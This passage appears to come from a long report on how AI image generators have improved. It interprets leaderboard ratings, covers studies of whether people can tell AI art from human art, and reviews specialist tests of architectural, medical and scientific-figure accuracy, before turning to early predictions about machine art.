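Sunburst, the stronger of the two GPT Image 2.5 models, is rated 653 points above DALL-E 2. Since $10^{-653/400}$ is about 0.023, $P$, Sunburst's expected share of the votes against DALL-E 2, is about 98%. The last step, from GPT Image 2 to Sunburst, is 24 points, which gives Sunburst only 53% of the votes. Each of those two ratings has a margin of error of 9 points, so if the errors are independent, the true share is probably between 52% and 55%.

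### The argument from trend

OpenAI's ratings rose by an average of 163 points a year over those four years. If that pace continues, its best model of September 2027 will be rated about 1358 and win 72% of votes against Sunburst. At the slower pace since April 2026, it would win about 58%.

Other developers are improving too. Grok Imagine Image 2.0 and Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6, both from August 2026, are rated within 25 points of GPT Image 2. Prices have also fallen. GPT Image 1.5 costs $133 per thousand pictures, while Meta's Muse Image, released seven months later, costs $10 and has a slightly higher rating. Open models, which people can download and fine-tune, are further behind. The best one on the list, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 (September 2026), is rated 1035, a little above GPT Image 1 from 17 months earlier. An illustrator training a LoRA today can therefore start from a better model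 than any available in early 2025.

The 24-point difference in the last row of the table comes from votes on single pictures made from text prompts, which don't measure much of what changed. OpenAI says that the 2.5 models are better at following instructions over several turns and at preserving the subjects of reference photos. On Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard*, where models have to change an existing picture, Sunburst leads GPT Image 2 by 59 points (1181 to 1122), which corresponds to an expected 58% of the votes. This comparison is more relevant than the 24 points for someone who works from photographs of a specimen and corrects the plate afterwards.

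Later figures from Arena, a site where users vote on the output of AI models, also suggest slower progress since the spring. In a text-to-image table of 21 November, Arena (2026) had GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst at 1,414, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst at 1,413 and GPT-Image-2 at 1,365. The newest model would thus win 57% of votes against the one from April, and almost exactly half against the one from September. In Arena's art category on 29 November, version 2.6 was four points behind 2.5. (The 2.6 entry in both cases is for its medium setting, so a higher setting might do better.)

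Slower growth in the ratings could mean that the models are improving more slowly, or that voters find the improvements harder to see. If two pictures both look fine at a glance, the vote is close to a coin toss, even if one has far fewer mistakes.

### A scale without a fixed zero

The formula uses only the gaps between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would change nothing. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by assigning 1000 points to one open model, FLUX.2 [dev]. A rating still depends on the voters, the prompts, and the other models being compared.

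Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* rated GPT Image 2 at 1339 in June 2026 and 1171 in late September, although there is no sign that the model had become worse. The gaps between models also changed. The open model Cosmos3-Super, in a version that plans its pictures, was 109 points behind GPT Image 2 in June and 178 behind in September. HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 had the same rating as GPT Image 1.5 in June but was 85 points lower three months later, a gap at which it would win only 38% of the votes between the two.

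The June ratings came from public votes. According to Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, the votes now come from screened evaluators, and the company replaces some prompts every month. It drops a prompt when the votes on it no longer separate better models from worse ones. That keeps the ranking informative, but it also means that ratings from 2024 and 2026 don't measure quite the same thing. A trend line should therefore take all its points from a single version of the table, as above, rather than use each model's score from the month it came out.

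The measured gap between two models can also differ from site to site. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a gain of 79 points over MAI-Image-2.5 on Arena, which means winning 61% of the votes between the two. On the September table from Artificial Analysis, the gain is 45 points, or 56%.

Still, it is hard to dispute that image models have improved. The top score in LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) was 1264 in mid-December 2025. In late November 2026, ByteDance's new Seedream 5.5 scored 1296 on the site, since renamed Arena, and came eleventh, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's results by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

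### Who votes, and on what

Artificial Analysis' published method doesn't require evaluators to have trained in any kind of illustration. They get short hints about what to look for, and they can't vote until they have spent a minimum time on both pictures. These measures probably make them more careful than casual visitors, but don't teach them to recognise specialist details such as an ovule.

The prompts cover ten uses, including architecture (with floor plans) and knowledge work (with diagrams), and nine abilities, including knowledge of real species, which is a broader range than critics sometimes assume. Each of the 90 combinations has equal weight. The "human anatomy" ability covers hands, faces and poses, but not the branches of an artery.

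A rough calculation shows how little a specialist's concerns could affect the result. Suppose two models draw equally attractive plates of *Victoria boliviana*, but only one draws the right number of ovules. If 2% of voters notice and choose the correct plate, and the other 98% split evenly, the better model gets 51% of the votes. That is a lead of 7 rating points, less than the usual margin of error. If such plates filled one whole combination out of the 90, the effect on the overall rating would be less than a tenth of a point. A model's botanical accuracy and its place in the table could therefore each improve without the other.

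The pictures are also small. Artificial Analysis uses 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which leaves about 300 by 300 pixels for each view on a plate with eleven views. Each model gets one attempt with its default settings and no reference image. A botanist who had a dozen photographs and an afternoon to work with the model would get better results, and would also examine them more closely.

Users write the prompts on Arena, and most are common requests. Arena puts about 43% of prompts in its photorealistic and cinematic category and about 10% in 3D imaging, though one prompt can count in several categories. The categories separate photographs from cartoons and logos, but even the art category is far too broad to isolate botanical plates.

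### Some kinds of picture improved more than others

The biggest jump of 2026 came in April, when Arena announced a score of 1,512 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, 242 points ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2. OpenAI and Google had traded the lead by small margins for months before that. A 242-point gap implies that GPT-Image-2 would win about 80% of head-to-head votes against Nano Banana 2.

According to launch reports, it scored 197 points higher than OpenAI's previous model in art and 316 points higher in text rendering, equivalent to winning 76% and 86% of the votes against that model. If those figures are right, a good part of the overall improvement came from spelling words correctly, which matters more for a poster than for a drawing of a flower.

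Those first figures may have been too high. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a new score for GPT-Image-2 on 5 May, this time based on the site's full user base. The launch reports had also given it a gain of 296 points for cartoons, anime and fantasy. By 25 May, the top two OpenAI models in Arena's table for that category had 1,402 and 1,248 points. These were probably GPT-Image-2 and its predecessor, in which case the gap had shrunk to 154 points. GPT-Image-2 would then be expected to win 71% of votes against its predecessor, down from 85%. The gain in art may have shrunk as well.

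The difference between categories probably isn't just an accident of the launch. Microsoft AI also reports a larger gain for MAI-Image-2.6 in text rendering (91 points) than overall (79), although the model improved in every category. Developers can check lettering by having a program read it back, but it's harder to write a program that checks whether the stippling on a petal follows the petal's shape.

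For specialist styles this result is mixed. The models have clearly become better at the clean labels that plates need, but anyone who treats the overall rating as a measure of drawing will overestimate how much the drawing has improved.

### Why Midjourney ranks low

Midjourney has a loyal following among people who care about style, but its best entry in Artificial Analysis's September table has only 878 points, 317 fewer than Sunburst. It used to do much better. When Artificial Analysis launched its ranking, *Image Generators in the Arena* reported that Midjourney v6 beat more than a dozen other models.

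Age is only part of the explanation. The newest Midjourney entry is an early version of v7 from April 2025, but GPT Image 1 came out in the same month and has 1010 points, enough to win about two votes in three against that version.

The test also rewards abilities that people don't usually go to Midjourney for. Several of the nine involve following instructions, such as drawing an exact number of objects, laying out a diagram or spelling a long text. A beautiful picture with four birds loses to a plain one with the requested five, at least if the voter reads the hint. The test also uses a single attempt with default settings, so it leaves out much of what Midjourney's users do, which is to pick from several pictures and steer the style with examples.

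Averaging also hides differences in taste. If 30% of voters always prefer one model and 70% always prefer its rival, the first model ends up 147 points behind, just as it would if every voter slightly preferred the rival. The first model is still the better tool for an art director in the 30%.

Krea's attempt to tune an image model towards one strong taste also made almost no difference to these votes. FLUX.1 Krea [dev] has 844 points and the standard FLUX.1 [dev] has 841, a gap well within the margin of error. A specialist style is about as far from average taste as Krea's was, so a developer who tuned a model for botanical illustrators should not expect a higher public rating.

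### Can people tell generated art from human art?

To test whether generated pictures pass as a person's work, researchers mix them with human-made pictures and ask people which are which. Votes comparing two models' pictures can't show this.

The best-known test is by the blogger Scott Alexander, who had earlier made a three-year bet about image prompts. In 2024 he asked readers of his blog, *Astral Codex Ten*, to judge whether each of 50 pictures in a range of styles was made by a person or by AI. About 11,000 people took part, and the median score was 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

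Alexander chose the pictures to make the test hard. He used respected human works and threw out AI submissions with garbled text, misshapen hands or similar faults. So the test shows that the best generated pictures of 2024, though not necessarily typical ones, could pass as human work with most people.

Training helps people spot AI pictures. In *Organic or Diffused* (2024), Ha and colleagues tested how well people and software could tell human art in seven styles from matching pictures by five image models. Crowdworkers were right about 59% of the time and professional artists about 75%. Thirteen artists with experience of spotting AI pictures reached 83%, and when they were wrong, they had usually mistaken human art for AI. The best automatic detector, Hive, did better still at 98%, although detecting AI is a different skill from finding an anatomical error.

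Asperti, George and colleagues (2025) later tested historical painting styles in *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles*. They generated 953 pictures with 12 image models, using 73 prompts for imaginary paintings from the past five centuries. About 600 people, mostly students and colleagues without training in art criticism, each saw 20 pictures, some generated and some real paintings from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. Participants mistook 29% of the generated pictures for human work and 20% of the human paintings for AI. With equal numbers of each, these error rates would mean they were right about 75% of the time.

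These viewers probably did so much better than Alexander's readers partly because of how the pictures were chosen. Asperti and colleagues kept only prompts for which most of the models produced the intended style. But they didn't remove every flawed picture, and their dataset records how serious the visible defects are. Their participants therefore had more obvious clues.

Most of the 953 pictures fooled few people, but a small number fooled everyone who saw them. With the same models and viewers, a test could therefore have suggested that nobody can recognise AI art or that everyone can, depending on which of these pictures it included.

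Choosing from several attempts raises the success rate quickly here too. If one picture in five has no visible giveaway, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one such picture. At the prices above, those ten cost between 10 cents and $1.33. For the same reason, pictures shared online are a poor guide to what a model usually produces.

However, choosing among several images works only if the person choosing can see the mistakes. Anybody can reject a hand with six fingers. But a layperson with ten plates of a water lily will probably choose the most attractive one, which may well have the wrong number of ovules. A botanist could use the same ten attempts to get much closer to a correct plate.

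### What gave the pictures away

Asperti and colleagues found that the main problem with the imitations was that they were too crisp and precise for their supposed period, not that they lacked detail. Asking for visible brushstrokes often made them more convincing, and so did soft, muted colours. Portraits and pictures of people or crowds were less convincing.

The models did best with modern styles such as Impressionism and Cubism, worse with Renaissance and Baroque painting, and worst of all with naïve art, the deliberately untrained style with flat space and odd proportions. The researchers suggest that image models lean towards realistic shading and perspective, which naïve painters avoid. (Some of these comparisons are weak. The top score went to Art Nouveau, which had one prompt, for a pencil sketch of a seated man.)

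Among specialist styles, the sharpness that spoils an imitation Rembrandt might do no harm in a pen-and-ink botanical plate, because botanical journals want crisp lines. But an architect's elevation, which shows a building from straight ahead without perspective, and most pixel art are flat, like naïve painting. If newer models still tend to add depth, they should do worse with these styles.

Familiarity matters for viewers too. Participants without a European background were more often wrong about pictures in 15th- to 17th-century styles. Europeans outnumbered them about six to one, so this is weak evidence, but it fits with the artists' higher scores in the test by Ha and colleagues.

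All 12 models are now old. Those in the September ratings have fewer than 900 points, and Sunburst would beat any of them at least 84% of the time, so one could reasonably expect a figure higher than 29% today. But models with higher ratings don't always produce images that pass for human more often. Stable Diffusion 1.5 did comparatively well at passing for human, although it is last in the Artificial Analysis table with 455 points. Asperti and colleagues attribute this partly to how loosely it follows prompts. If a model is asked for a Renaissance painting and produces a convincing Cubist one, the image doesn't match the request, but it can still fool a viewer who never sees the prompt.

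Tuning models on votes might even make imitations easier to spot, if voters like the sharp, dramatic look that gave these paintings away. Finding out whether this has happened since 2025 would require repeating the test with current models.

### Do artists get better results from the same model?

The tests so far compare pictures and leave open how much depends on the person writing the prompt. An illustrator using an image model may be a stronger competitor to traditional illustration than the model alone or a layperson using it.

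*Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 professional visual artists with 49 laypeople of similar education and language background. The artists had worked in the field for 22 years on average. Everyone used Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, an already dated image model chosen for its speed.

Each participant saw eight pictures, one at a time. For the first four, they wrote prompts to copy the picture as closely as possible. For the other four, they tried to make something as different as possible, although the first words of the prompt were fixed. They had two minutes to write each prompt and could use up to 30 words. The model then produced four versions, and participants had 30 seconds to choose the best.

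The researchers used CLIP to score the cosine similarity between the original and the new picture, where 1 is a perfect match. In the copying task, artists averaged about 0.9 and laypeople 0.03 lower. In the creative task, where a lower score is better, artists scored 0.02 lower than laypeople. Both differences were statistically significant but small. The best result in each task also came from an artist.

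These scores may miss some of what artists do well. Asperti and colleagues note that CLIP is good at recognising what a picture shows but often does poorly on style and period. An artist who captured the brushwork exactly might therefore have received little credit. Thirty words also left little room for expertise, and nobody could attach a reference image or ask for a correction.

Artists were no better than laypeople at picking the best of the four versions. But the versions were usually almost identical (an average similarity of 0.93 when copying), so this is weak evidence that a trained eye adds little at the choosing stage. The task also differed from checking a plate, because the original was on the screen for comparison and participants needed no knowledge of the subject to see which version was closer.

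Eisenmann and colleagues also gave the tasks to GPT-4o, a language model that could look at the pictures and write prompts for the same image model. It copied the pictures about as well as the artists did and better than the laypeople. In the creative task it scored higher on average than both groups, though its results were less varied and the best human results were still better. So by 2024 a language model could supply much of the artists' advantage in wording prompts. Current products do this by default when they plan a picture before drawing it, so illustrators gain less from clever prompts and more from knowing what to correct.

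## How do the pictures fare when specialists check them for accuracy?

Specialists who check generated pictures usually find a lot to correct. In one test, two architectural historians accepted 42% of the images. In another, health professionals judged about 80% of the pictures of hearts to be wrong or made up. But most such tests used image models from 2023 to January 2025, which today's models easily beat in public votes. The tests of 2026 models mostly cover scientific diagrams. The overall arrangement of these diagrams is now usually right, but many labels and connections are still wrong.

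### Buildings with too much ornament

Historical architecture suits a test of accuracy because a trained person can check many of its rules at a glance. Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture inside the mirage*, wrote 30 prompts, 20 for building styles such as Byzantine and Art Deco and ten for single elements such as a mansard roof. In January 2025 they gave each prompt to Adobe Firefly, DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 3, Microsoft Image Generator and Midjourney, and collected four images each time. That made 600 images, counting four that Firefly failed to produce. Two architectural historians marked each image as accurate or inaccurate against written criteria and settled their disagreements by discussion.

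Imagen 3 did best, with 52% of its images accurate, and Microsoft's generator did worst, with 32%. The average was 42%. Results were much worse for obscure subjects:

| Subject of the prompt | Sets with all four images right | Sets with all four wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 41% | 35% |
| Intermediate | 28% | 42% |
| Rare | 4% | 64% |

This fits the evidence that models learn rare concepts poorly, but it is a rougher test because only five of the 30 subjects were rare, and one of the historians judged rarity by how common a subject is in architectural history, without counting how many training pictures showed it.

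The four images in a set also tended to be all accurate or all inaccurate. If each image had an independent 42% chance of being accurate, all four would be accurate in 3% of sets and all four inaccurate in 11%. The actual figures were 31% and 42%. Some prompts were easier than others, which explains at least part of this pattern. The pattern also means that a user who asks again will often get the same mistake. Making ten pictures and keeping the best therefore helps less when the model hasn't learned a convention than when it makes an occasional error, such as a misshapen hand.

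The clearest example is the capital, the carved top of a column. A Doric capital is a plain round cushion under a square slab. An Ionic one has a pair of large scrolls, and a Corinthian one looks like an upside-down bell covered in acanthus leaves. The five generators got 5% of the Doric and Ionic capitals right and 95% of the Corinthian ones. About 60% of the Doric and Ionic images looked more or less Corinthian.

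Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because Doric and Ionic capitals are among the best-known forms in Western architecture. Magrill and colleagues suggest that image models give more weight to local texture than to overall shape, which would favour carved leaves over a plain outline. They also wonder whether the captions in the training data distinguish the three types well enough. Tuning on popular votes could also favour leaves, if voters find them more attractive than a bare cushion. The test can't separate these possible causes.

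The 95% is also less impressive than it looks, because a generator that drew a Corinthian capital for every prompt would score 100% on Corinthian and zero on the other two. To find out whether a model has learned a convention, a tester also has to ask for the ones most similar to it. For *Victoria boliviana*, the tester would also request plates of *V. amazonica* and *V. cruziana* and check that the seeds and ovules differ.

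The same tendency caused errors in whole buildings. Several generators added floors to buildings in the International Style, a plain modern style, although the pictures seemed to copy Le Corbusier's two-storey Villa Savoye. Some Gothic Revival churches, which should look like 19th-century work, had the large windows and dense stone tracery of the late 15th century.

The criteria contain at least one mistake. They date Carolingian architecture to the early 4th century and link it to the emperor Constantine, but the style is named after the dynasty of Charlemagne, who ruled more than four centuries later. The visible features they list, such as round arches and patterned stonework, do fit the later style, so the mistake may not have changed any marks.

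### Medical pictures and invented anatomy

Doctors and anatomists have run many more of these tests. *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 studies that graded generated pictures of anatomy or medical procedures. In one of them, Temsah and colleagues (2024) asked 33 health professionals to rate 110 DALL-E 3 pictures of normal and malformed hearts. The raters judged 80.8% of the pictures incorrect or fabricated and 78.1% unusable for teaching. The text was wrong in 85.2%.

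A result like this could mean that the pictures are bad or that no picture would satisfy the graders. Two of the other studies addressed this by including human illustrations. Moin and colleagues (2024) asked four reviewers to mark pictures of corneal transplants. The human illustrations scored 97.1%, while those from DALL-E 3 and a specialised medical illustration system scored 29.2% and 37.5%. Petroff and colleagues (2024) had four corneal surgeons mark pictures of laser eye surgery, and the scores were nearly the same: 95.6% for the human illustrations and 32.8% and 38.9% for the AI systems. Illustrators could therefore meet these demanding criteria.

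In *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence Generated Images for Hand Surgery Patient Education*, Duggan, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) asked six image generators for labelled pictures of five common hand operations, 50 times each, for a total of 1,500 pictures. A hand surgery fellow, a resident and a medical student gave each picture up to two points on each of five criteria. The team did not score a proper illustration for comparison, but assumed that one would get full marks.

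For detail and clarity, four of the six generators scored 1.99 or 2.00 out of 2. For anatomical accuracy, the best of them, DALL-E, scored 0.80. All but three of the 1,500 pictures (99.8%) contained some invented anatomy. One small made-up bone fragment was enough to count, even if it didn't distract from the rest of the picture, so that figure sounds worse than it is. But some pictures no longer resembled a human hand.

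A model can also get details wrong even when the proportions are right. For *A Validity Analysis of Text-to-Image Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025), Haider, Prabha and colleagues generated 736 pictures of the head with four models, and four reviewers scored them from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had made each one. DALL-E 3's faces had an average profile angle of 171.00 degrees, compared with 170.96 in a standard atlas. Yet all four models had serious trouble with nerves, blood vessels, the small holes in the skull they pass through, and the places where muscles attach. The models did best on the surface of the face. Midjourney's pictures of the bones scored 4.27 for looks and 3.28 for anatomical detail.

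Image models also had trouble with asymmetry. Wang, Song and colleagues report that Kumar and colleagues (2024) generated recognisable pictures of hypothyroidism, which changes both sides of the face alike. But they had to edit the pictures of Horner syndrome by hand, because it makes one eyelid droop and one pupil shrink. This may be because the models were trained mostly on symmetrical faces.

Davis and colleagues (2025) got higher marks for neurosurgical pictures by writing more detailed prompts, but pictures of complicated blood vessels remained unreliable. Bae and colleagues (2025) tested DALL-E 2, Midjourney 5 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, then repeated the exercise with DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 6. Image quality improved with the newer models, but the researchers still thought the pictures needed a professional medical illustrator.

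These studies used different subjects and criteria, so averaging their percentages would be a mistake. Ratings can also depend on the grader's experience. In Yang and colleagues (2025), senior eye doctors rated generated pictures more critically than junior ones did. A common standard may help, and *Expert-validated criteria for evaluating 2D anatomical images* (August 2026) provides a checklist agreed among experts. Its items include whether neighbouring structures are correctly placed and whether a cross-section is cut in the right plane.

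Accuracy is easier to get when the model doesn't have to invent the anatomy. Wang, Song and colleagues describe image generators that follow an outline of each structure when they produce a breast or lung scan. The outlines control the anatomy better than a text prompt does, though only in the narrow task each generator was built for. Kawalec-Rutkowska and Simka propose a similar method for illustration. Ordinary software would build the correct structure from a 3D atlas, and the AI would only apply the style, angle and lighting.

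### Why AI graders are too kind

Panels of surgeons are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models that can process images to score the pictures instead. Moin et al. and Petroff et al. both tried this with ChatGPT-4o, which gave the generated pictures much higher scores than the human reviewers did.

One probable reason is that the grader and the image model lack the same specialist knowledge. If neither has learned where a corneal graft goes, the grader can't detect a misplaced one. But graders also miss faults that people can see without medical training.

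In *SciDiagBench*, a test of scientific diagrams, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 110 diagrams made by a program called AutoFigure and found severe defects, such as missing characters and overlapping text, in 98 of them. GPT-5.4, acting as the grader, failed to identify the defects in 52 of the 98. In 39 of those cases, it described them as good points and gave high marks. It noticed the defects in the other 46 defective diagrams but took off fewer points than the marking rules required.

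They suggest that an AI grader may judge a picture's accuracy by its tidy layout and recognisable objects, as people also do, because these are easier to notice than a wrong fact or a missing logical step.

GPT-5.4's errors mostly favoured the generated diagrams. Three PhD students compared these diagrams with the originals from published papers. GPT-5.4 agreed with the students in 54% of the 24 pairs where they strongly preferred the original, which is close to chance, and in all six pairs where they strongly preferred the generated diagram.

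The choice of grader and the way it is questioned both affect the results. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the students in 88% of those 24 pairs. Over all the pairs, its agreement rose from 70% to 86% when Wang, Li and colleagues replaced general criteria with criteria for each type of diagram and added notes on how people apply them. An AI grader would probably do better with "Are there between 8 and 14 ovules in each chamber?" than with "Is this plate accurate?", but writing the first question requires knowledge of the subject.

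### Scientific figures by 2026 models

*Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (Chang, Ai and colleagues, April 2026) is the most detailed test of recent models. It tested nine image models on 1,300 illustrations from Nature Portfolio journals. People with PhDs in the relevant fields described each illustration in a prompt, and the models drew it from the description.

To score the results, the researchers used an AI model to break each original into small elements, which human experts then corrected. There are four kinds: objects, labels, relations (such as an arrow from one object to another) and features of the layout. A label's score is

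$$m=E\left(\tfrac12R+\tfrac12A\right)$$

where $E$ is 1 if the wording matches exactly and 0 otherwise, $R$ is 1 if the label is readable, and $A$ is 1 if it belongs to the right object. A perfectly spelled label that points at the wrong organ gets 0.5, and a label with one wrong letter gets nothing. An object has to be present to score at all, and then earns half a mark for the right number and half for roughly the right place. (A water lily with twice as many ovules as it should have would still get half a mark for them.) The score for following instructions is the average over the four kinds:

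| Model | Objects | Labels | Relations | Layout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] (open model) | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

The low scores for labels are surprising, since GPT Image 2 impressed voters with its lettering. The exact-match rule partly explains them, because a correct synonym gets no credit. These figures are also much more crowded than a poster. The prompts for biology and medicine call for about 21 labels on average, so a score of 0.39 is equivalent to getting about eight right and missing the rest.

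About 30% of what GPT Image 2 drew, and about half of its text, had no basis in the prompt or the original. But it supplied a third of the useful details that were in the original but not in the prompt.

About two-thirds of the gain from GPT Image 1.5 to GPT Image 2 came from layout. Labels improved by only 0.03 and objects by 0.02, so the improvement would be more noticeable at a glance than on a close reading.

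AI graders, including GPT-5.4, produced these scores too. To check them, Chang and colleagues had three experts mark each of 1,080 generated figures, and GPT-5.4's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.84 to 0.89, depending on the measure. This makes the scores good evidence of which pictures are better, but weaker evidence of how good they are, because adding 0.2 to every score would not change the correlation. Given GPT-5.4's record with defective diagrams, the 0.66 could well be too high.

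*PaperBanana* (Zhu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Its program combines Nano Banana Pro with language-model agents that find similar published diagrams, plan the new one, refine its style and criticise three successive drafts. The paper tests the program on 292 diagrams that explain the methods of papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Gemini 3 Pro compared each result with the human-made diagram, on a scale where 50 means equally good. The program scored 60.2 overall.

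On faithfulness to the paper, though, it scored 45.8, a little worse than the humans. It could still win overall because looks and brevity break ties between faithfulness and readability, and it scored 72.1 for looks and 80.7 for brevity. Most of the remaining errors were in the connections, such as arrows that pointed the wrong way or ended in the wrong place. The AI critic often missed these errors, and the judge probably missed some too, since it was the same language model.

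Zhu and colleagues also measured what each stage contributes. Refining the style raised the score for looks from 67.4 to 72.1 but cut faithfulness from 39.2 to 30.7, because it sometimes removed technical details. The rounds of criticism then raised faithfulness to 45.8. An illustrator who asks a model to make a correct but plain plate more attractive should therefore check its accuracy again.

The lead over humans disappeared when other researchers repeated the test in *Crafter* (2026), with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Nano Banana Pro on its own fell from 43.2 to 22.4, and PaperBanana fell from 60.2 to 36.0. PaperBanana's two scores aren't perfectly comparable because its agents also ran on a newer language model, but that model should have raised its score. Crafter's system, which tries several plans and keeps a structured list of corrections, scored about 50, level with the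 humans.

GPT Image 2 scored only 1.4 in the same rerun, near the bottom, although it came first in Chang and colleagues' test. Part of the gap is probably due to the tasks. Chang and colleagues describe the picture, while PaperBanana's test supplies about 3,000 words from a research paper and leaves the model to work out what to draw. Even so, the model's performance is hard to summarise in one number.

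In SciDiagBench, PhD students compared published diagrams with ones made by the same generation of models. GPT-5.4 read each paper and wrote a prompt, and Nano Banana Pro (also called Gemini 3 Pro Image) drew the diagram. The students preferred the published diagram in 70 of 105 pairs and the generated one in 35. Most of these preferences were slight. This is a good result for a system that nobody corrected along the way.

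It did best on graphical abstracts, which summarise a paper in one picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored them at 0.62, where 0.5 means as good as the original. Family-tree diagrams got 0.42 and worked examples with real data got 0.37. Wang, Li and colleagues also left out chemical structures, maps drawn from data and mechanical engineering drawings because they thought specialised software suited them better. These have some of the strictest conventions in scientific illustration, so the students' verdict is probably too favourable to apply to specialist styles in general.

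### Two contrasting cases: pixel art and Chinese poems

None of these tests covers pixel art, but checking it hardly requires experts, because a program can test its two basic rules. If a game character 64 dots wide and 64 dots high fills a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, each dot should be a block of 16 by 16 identical pixels. A program can inspect all 4,096 blocks and count the colours in less than a second.

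Ball calls pixel art "a style, not a format", which describes the problem well. An image model can produce the blocky look, but nothing in how it draws forces the blocks to line up. The usual repair is to keep one colour from each block and replace it with the nearest colour in the palette, so that every block lines up and every colour comes from the palette.

The repair can also ruin the drawing. If the model makes its blocks 17 pixels wide instead of 16, they are half a block out of place after eight blocks. A character's eye may be a single dot, so it can vanish or double in width. Someone then has to redraw it and check that the character looks the same in every frame of an animation. This is still much easier than finding an invented nerve, because a game character has no specimen to match and anybody can see a missing eye.

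Chinese poetry illustration has almost the opposite difficulty. *TangPoetryBench* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four image models could illustrate 320 Tang dynasty poems as traditional Chinese paintings. The models were Nano Banana Pro, GPT Image 1, Seedream 4.5 and Midjourney v7. Raters scored the results on ten criteria, including artistic style, the poem's central image and its emotion.

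The first three models scored 91 to 96 out of 100 for style, 84 to 87 for the central image and 80 to 82 for emotion. Midjourney scored much lower, with 69 for style and 60 for emotion. The models failed mostly on poems built on a historical allusion or an abstract feeling, with no scene to paint. A poem's length made almost no difference.

Hu and colleagues attribute much of the models' trouble with emotion to faces that viewers can't read. In 15% of cases where the poem called for emotion, raters reported that the figure was seen from behind or from too far away to make out its expression. Midjourney had the highest rate, at 26.5%, and GPT Image 1 the lowest, at 3.8%, which matches how they ranked on emotion.

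The high marks for style call for some caution because only five of the 191 raters were experts and most pictures had a single rater. The raters also judged whether a picture suited classical taste, which is a much easier standard to meet than a historian's checklist. But if a client wants a pleasant Chinese-style painting for a book of poems, these models are already close to good enough.

### What can tests of old models still tell us?

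Many of the pictures in the medical studies came from DALL-E 3, an old model that OpenAI has switched off for developers. Based on the September ratings, voters would prefer GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst to it about 92% of the time. Magrill and colleagues published in January 2026, but their images were already a year old. It is therefore very probably too pessimistic to cite 42% accuracy in architecture, or invented anatomy in 99.8% of hand pictures, as the state of AI in late 2026.

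The old results are still useful because they show that a model can get the top score for clarity and still be inaccurate. Four generators got almost full marks for clarity but invented anatomy in nearly every picture.

They also indicate which mistakes to look for in newer models. The tendency to add ornament seems to have persisted, at least in part. In October 2026, Ball wrote that AI pictures are now recognizable by their excessive glow and drama, with nothing left plain, rather than by bad spelling and extra fingers. This is one person's impression, mainly from posters and game art, but it describes the same fault that turned Doric capitals into Corinthian ones.

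The newer tests are better evidence of current ability, but they cover a different kind of work. Chang and colleagues found that in April 2026 GPT Image 2 made many errors in labels and relations. They don't show how it would draw the arteries of the hand. OpenAI has also released versions 2.5 and 2.6 since then.

*Widely available, general-purpose generative AI applications for radiology education*, a more recent study published in July 2026, used GPT-5 and Gemini to make teaching scans of children's heads and necks. Eight radiologists judged whether the images were good enough to teach with. For 19 of 22 scenarios, GPT-5 produced at least one image that at least one radiologist accepted. For only four did it produce an image that more than three-quarters of them accepted. All eight accepted a picture of a skull fracture. This is real progress from pictures that didn't resemble a hand, though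 scans and drawings are different tasks, and the success rate depends heavily on how many radiologists must accept an image.

The cleanest way to measure progress would be to repeat an old test with new models. Magrill and colleagues have published their prompts, criteria and images, so the same two historians could mark new pictures mixed in with the old ones, without knowing which were which. Generating four images for each of the 30 prompts would cost about $16 per model at GPT Image 1.5's price.

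Accuracy might improve in jumps. Because the sets of images were so often all correct or all wrong, a model that has learned what a Doric capital looks like could go from drawing almost none correctly to almost all of them in a single release. The average could rise quickly this way while accuracy on some rarer forms, such as the pendentive (the curved triangle that joins a dome to a square room), stayed near zero.

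## What was predicted about machines and art before 2022, and what came of it?

Most early predictions about machine art set dates that passed long before machines could fulfil them. By the 2010s, the usual mistake was to underestimate machines, and economists and engineers said that creative work was among the safest from automation. Forecasts from surveys of AI researchers were more accurate for songs, but the best-known list of milestones, from 2016, did not include drawing a picture.

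### A composing computer by 1967

In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would write music that critics would accept as having "considerable aesthetic value". Simon had presented the paper in November 1957, so the deadline was November 1967. They also predicted that a computer would become world chess champion and prove an important new theorem by then.

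They based this on their own programs, which proved theorems in logic with heuristics (rules of thumb for picking a promising next step). If thinking in general works this way, composing is another kind of problem-solving, and a program can learn it from the way composers work. Walter Reitman, a colleague of Simon's, later recorded a composer thinking aloud while writing a fugue, and used the recordings to help design a computer model of human thought.

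A computer at the University of Illinois had already produced a string quartet, the *Illiac Suite*, before Simon spoke. But critics treated it as a curiosity, and nothing from the next ten years did much better. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by EMI, the composer David Cope's program, for Bach. A computer beat the world chess champion that same year, so both predictions were about 30 years early.

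Even the Oregon result doesn't quite settle the music prediction, because the audience was guessing who wrote a piece, while the prediction was about critics judging its value. Simon and Newell also didn't say how many critics had to agree, so on a lenient reading, one favorable review in 1965 might have been enough.

### Kurzweil's art software

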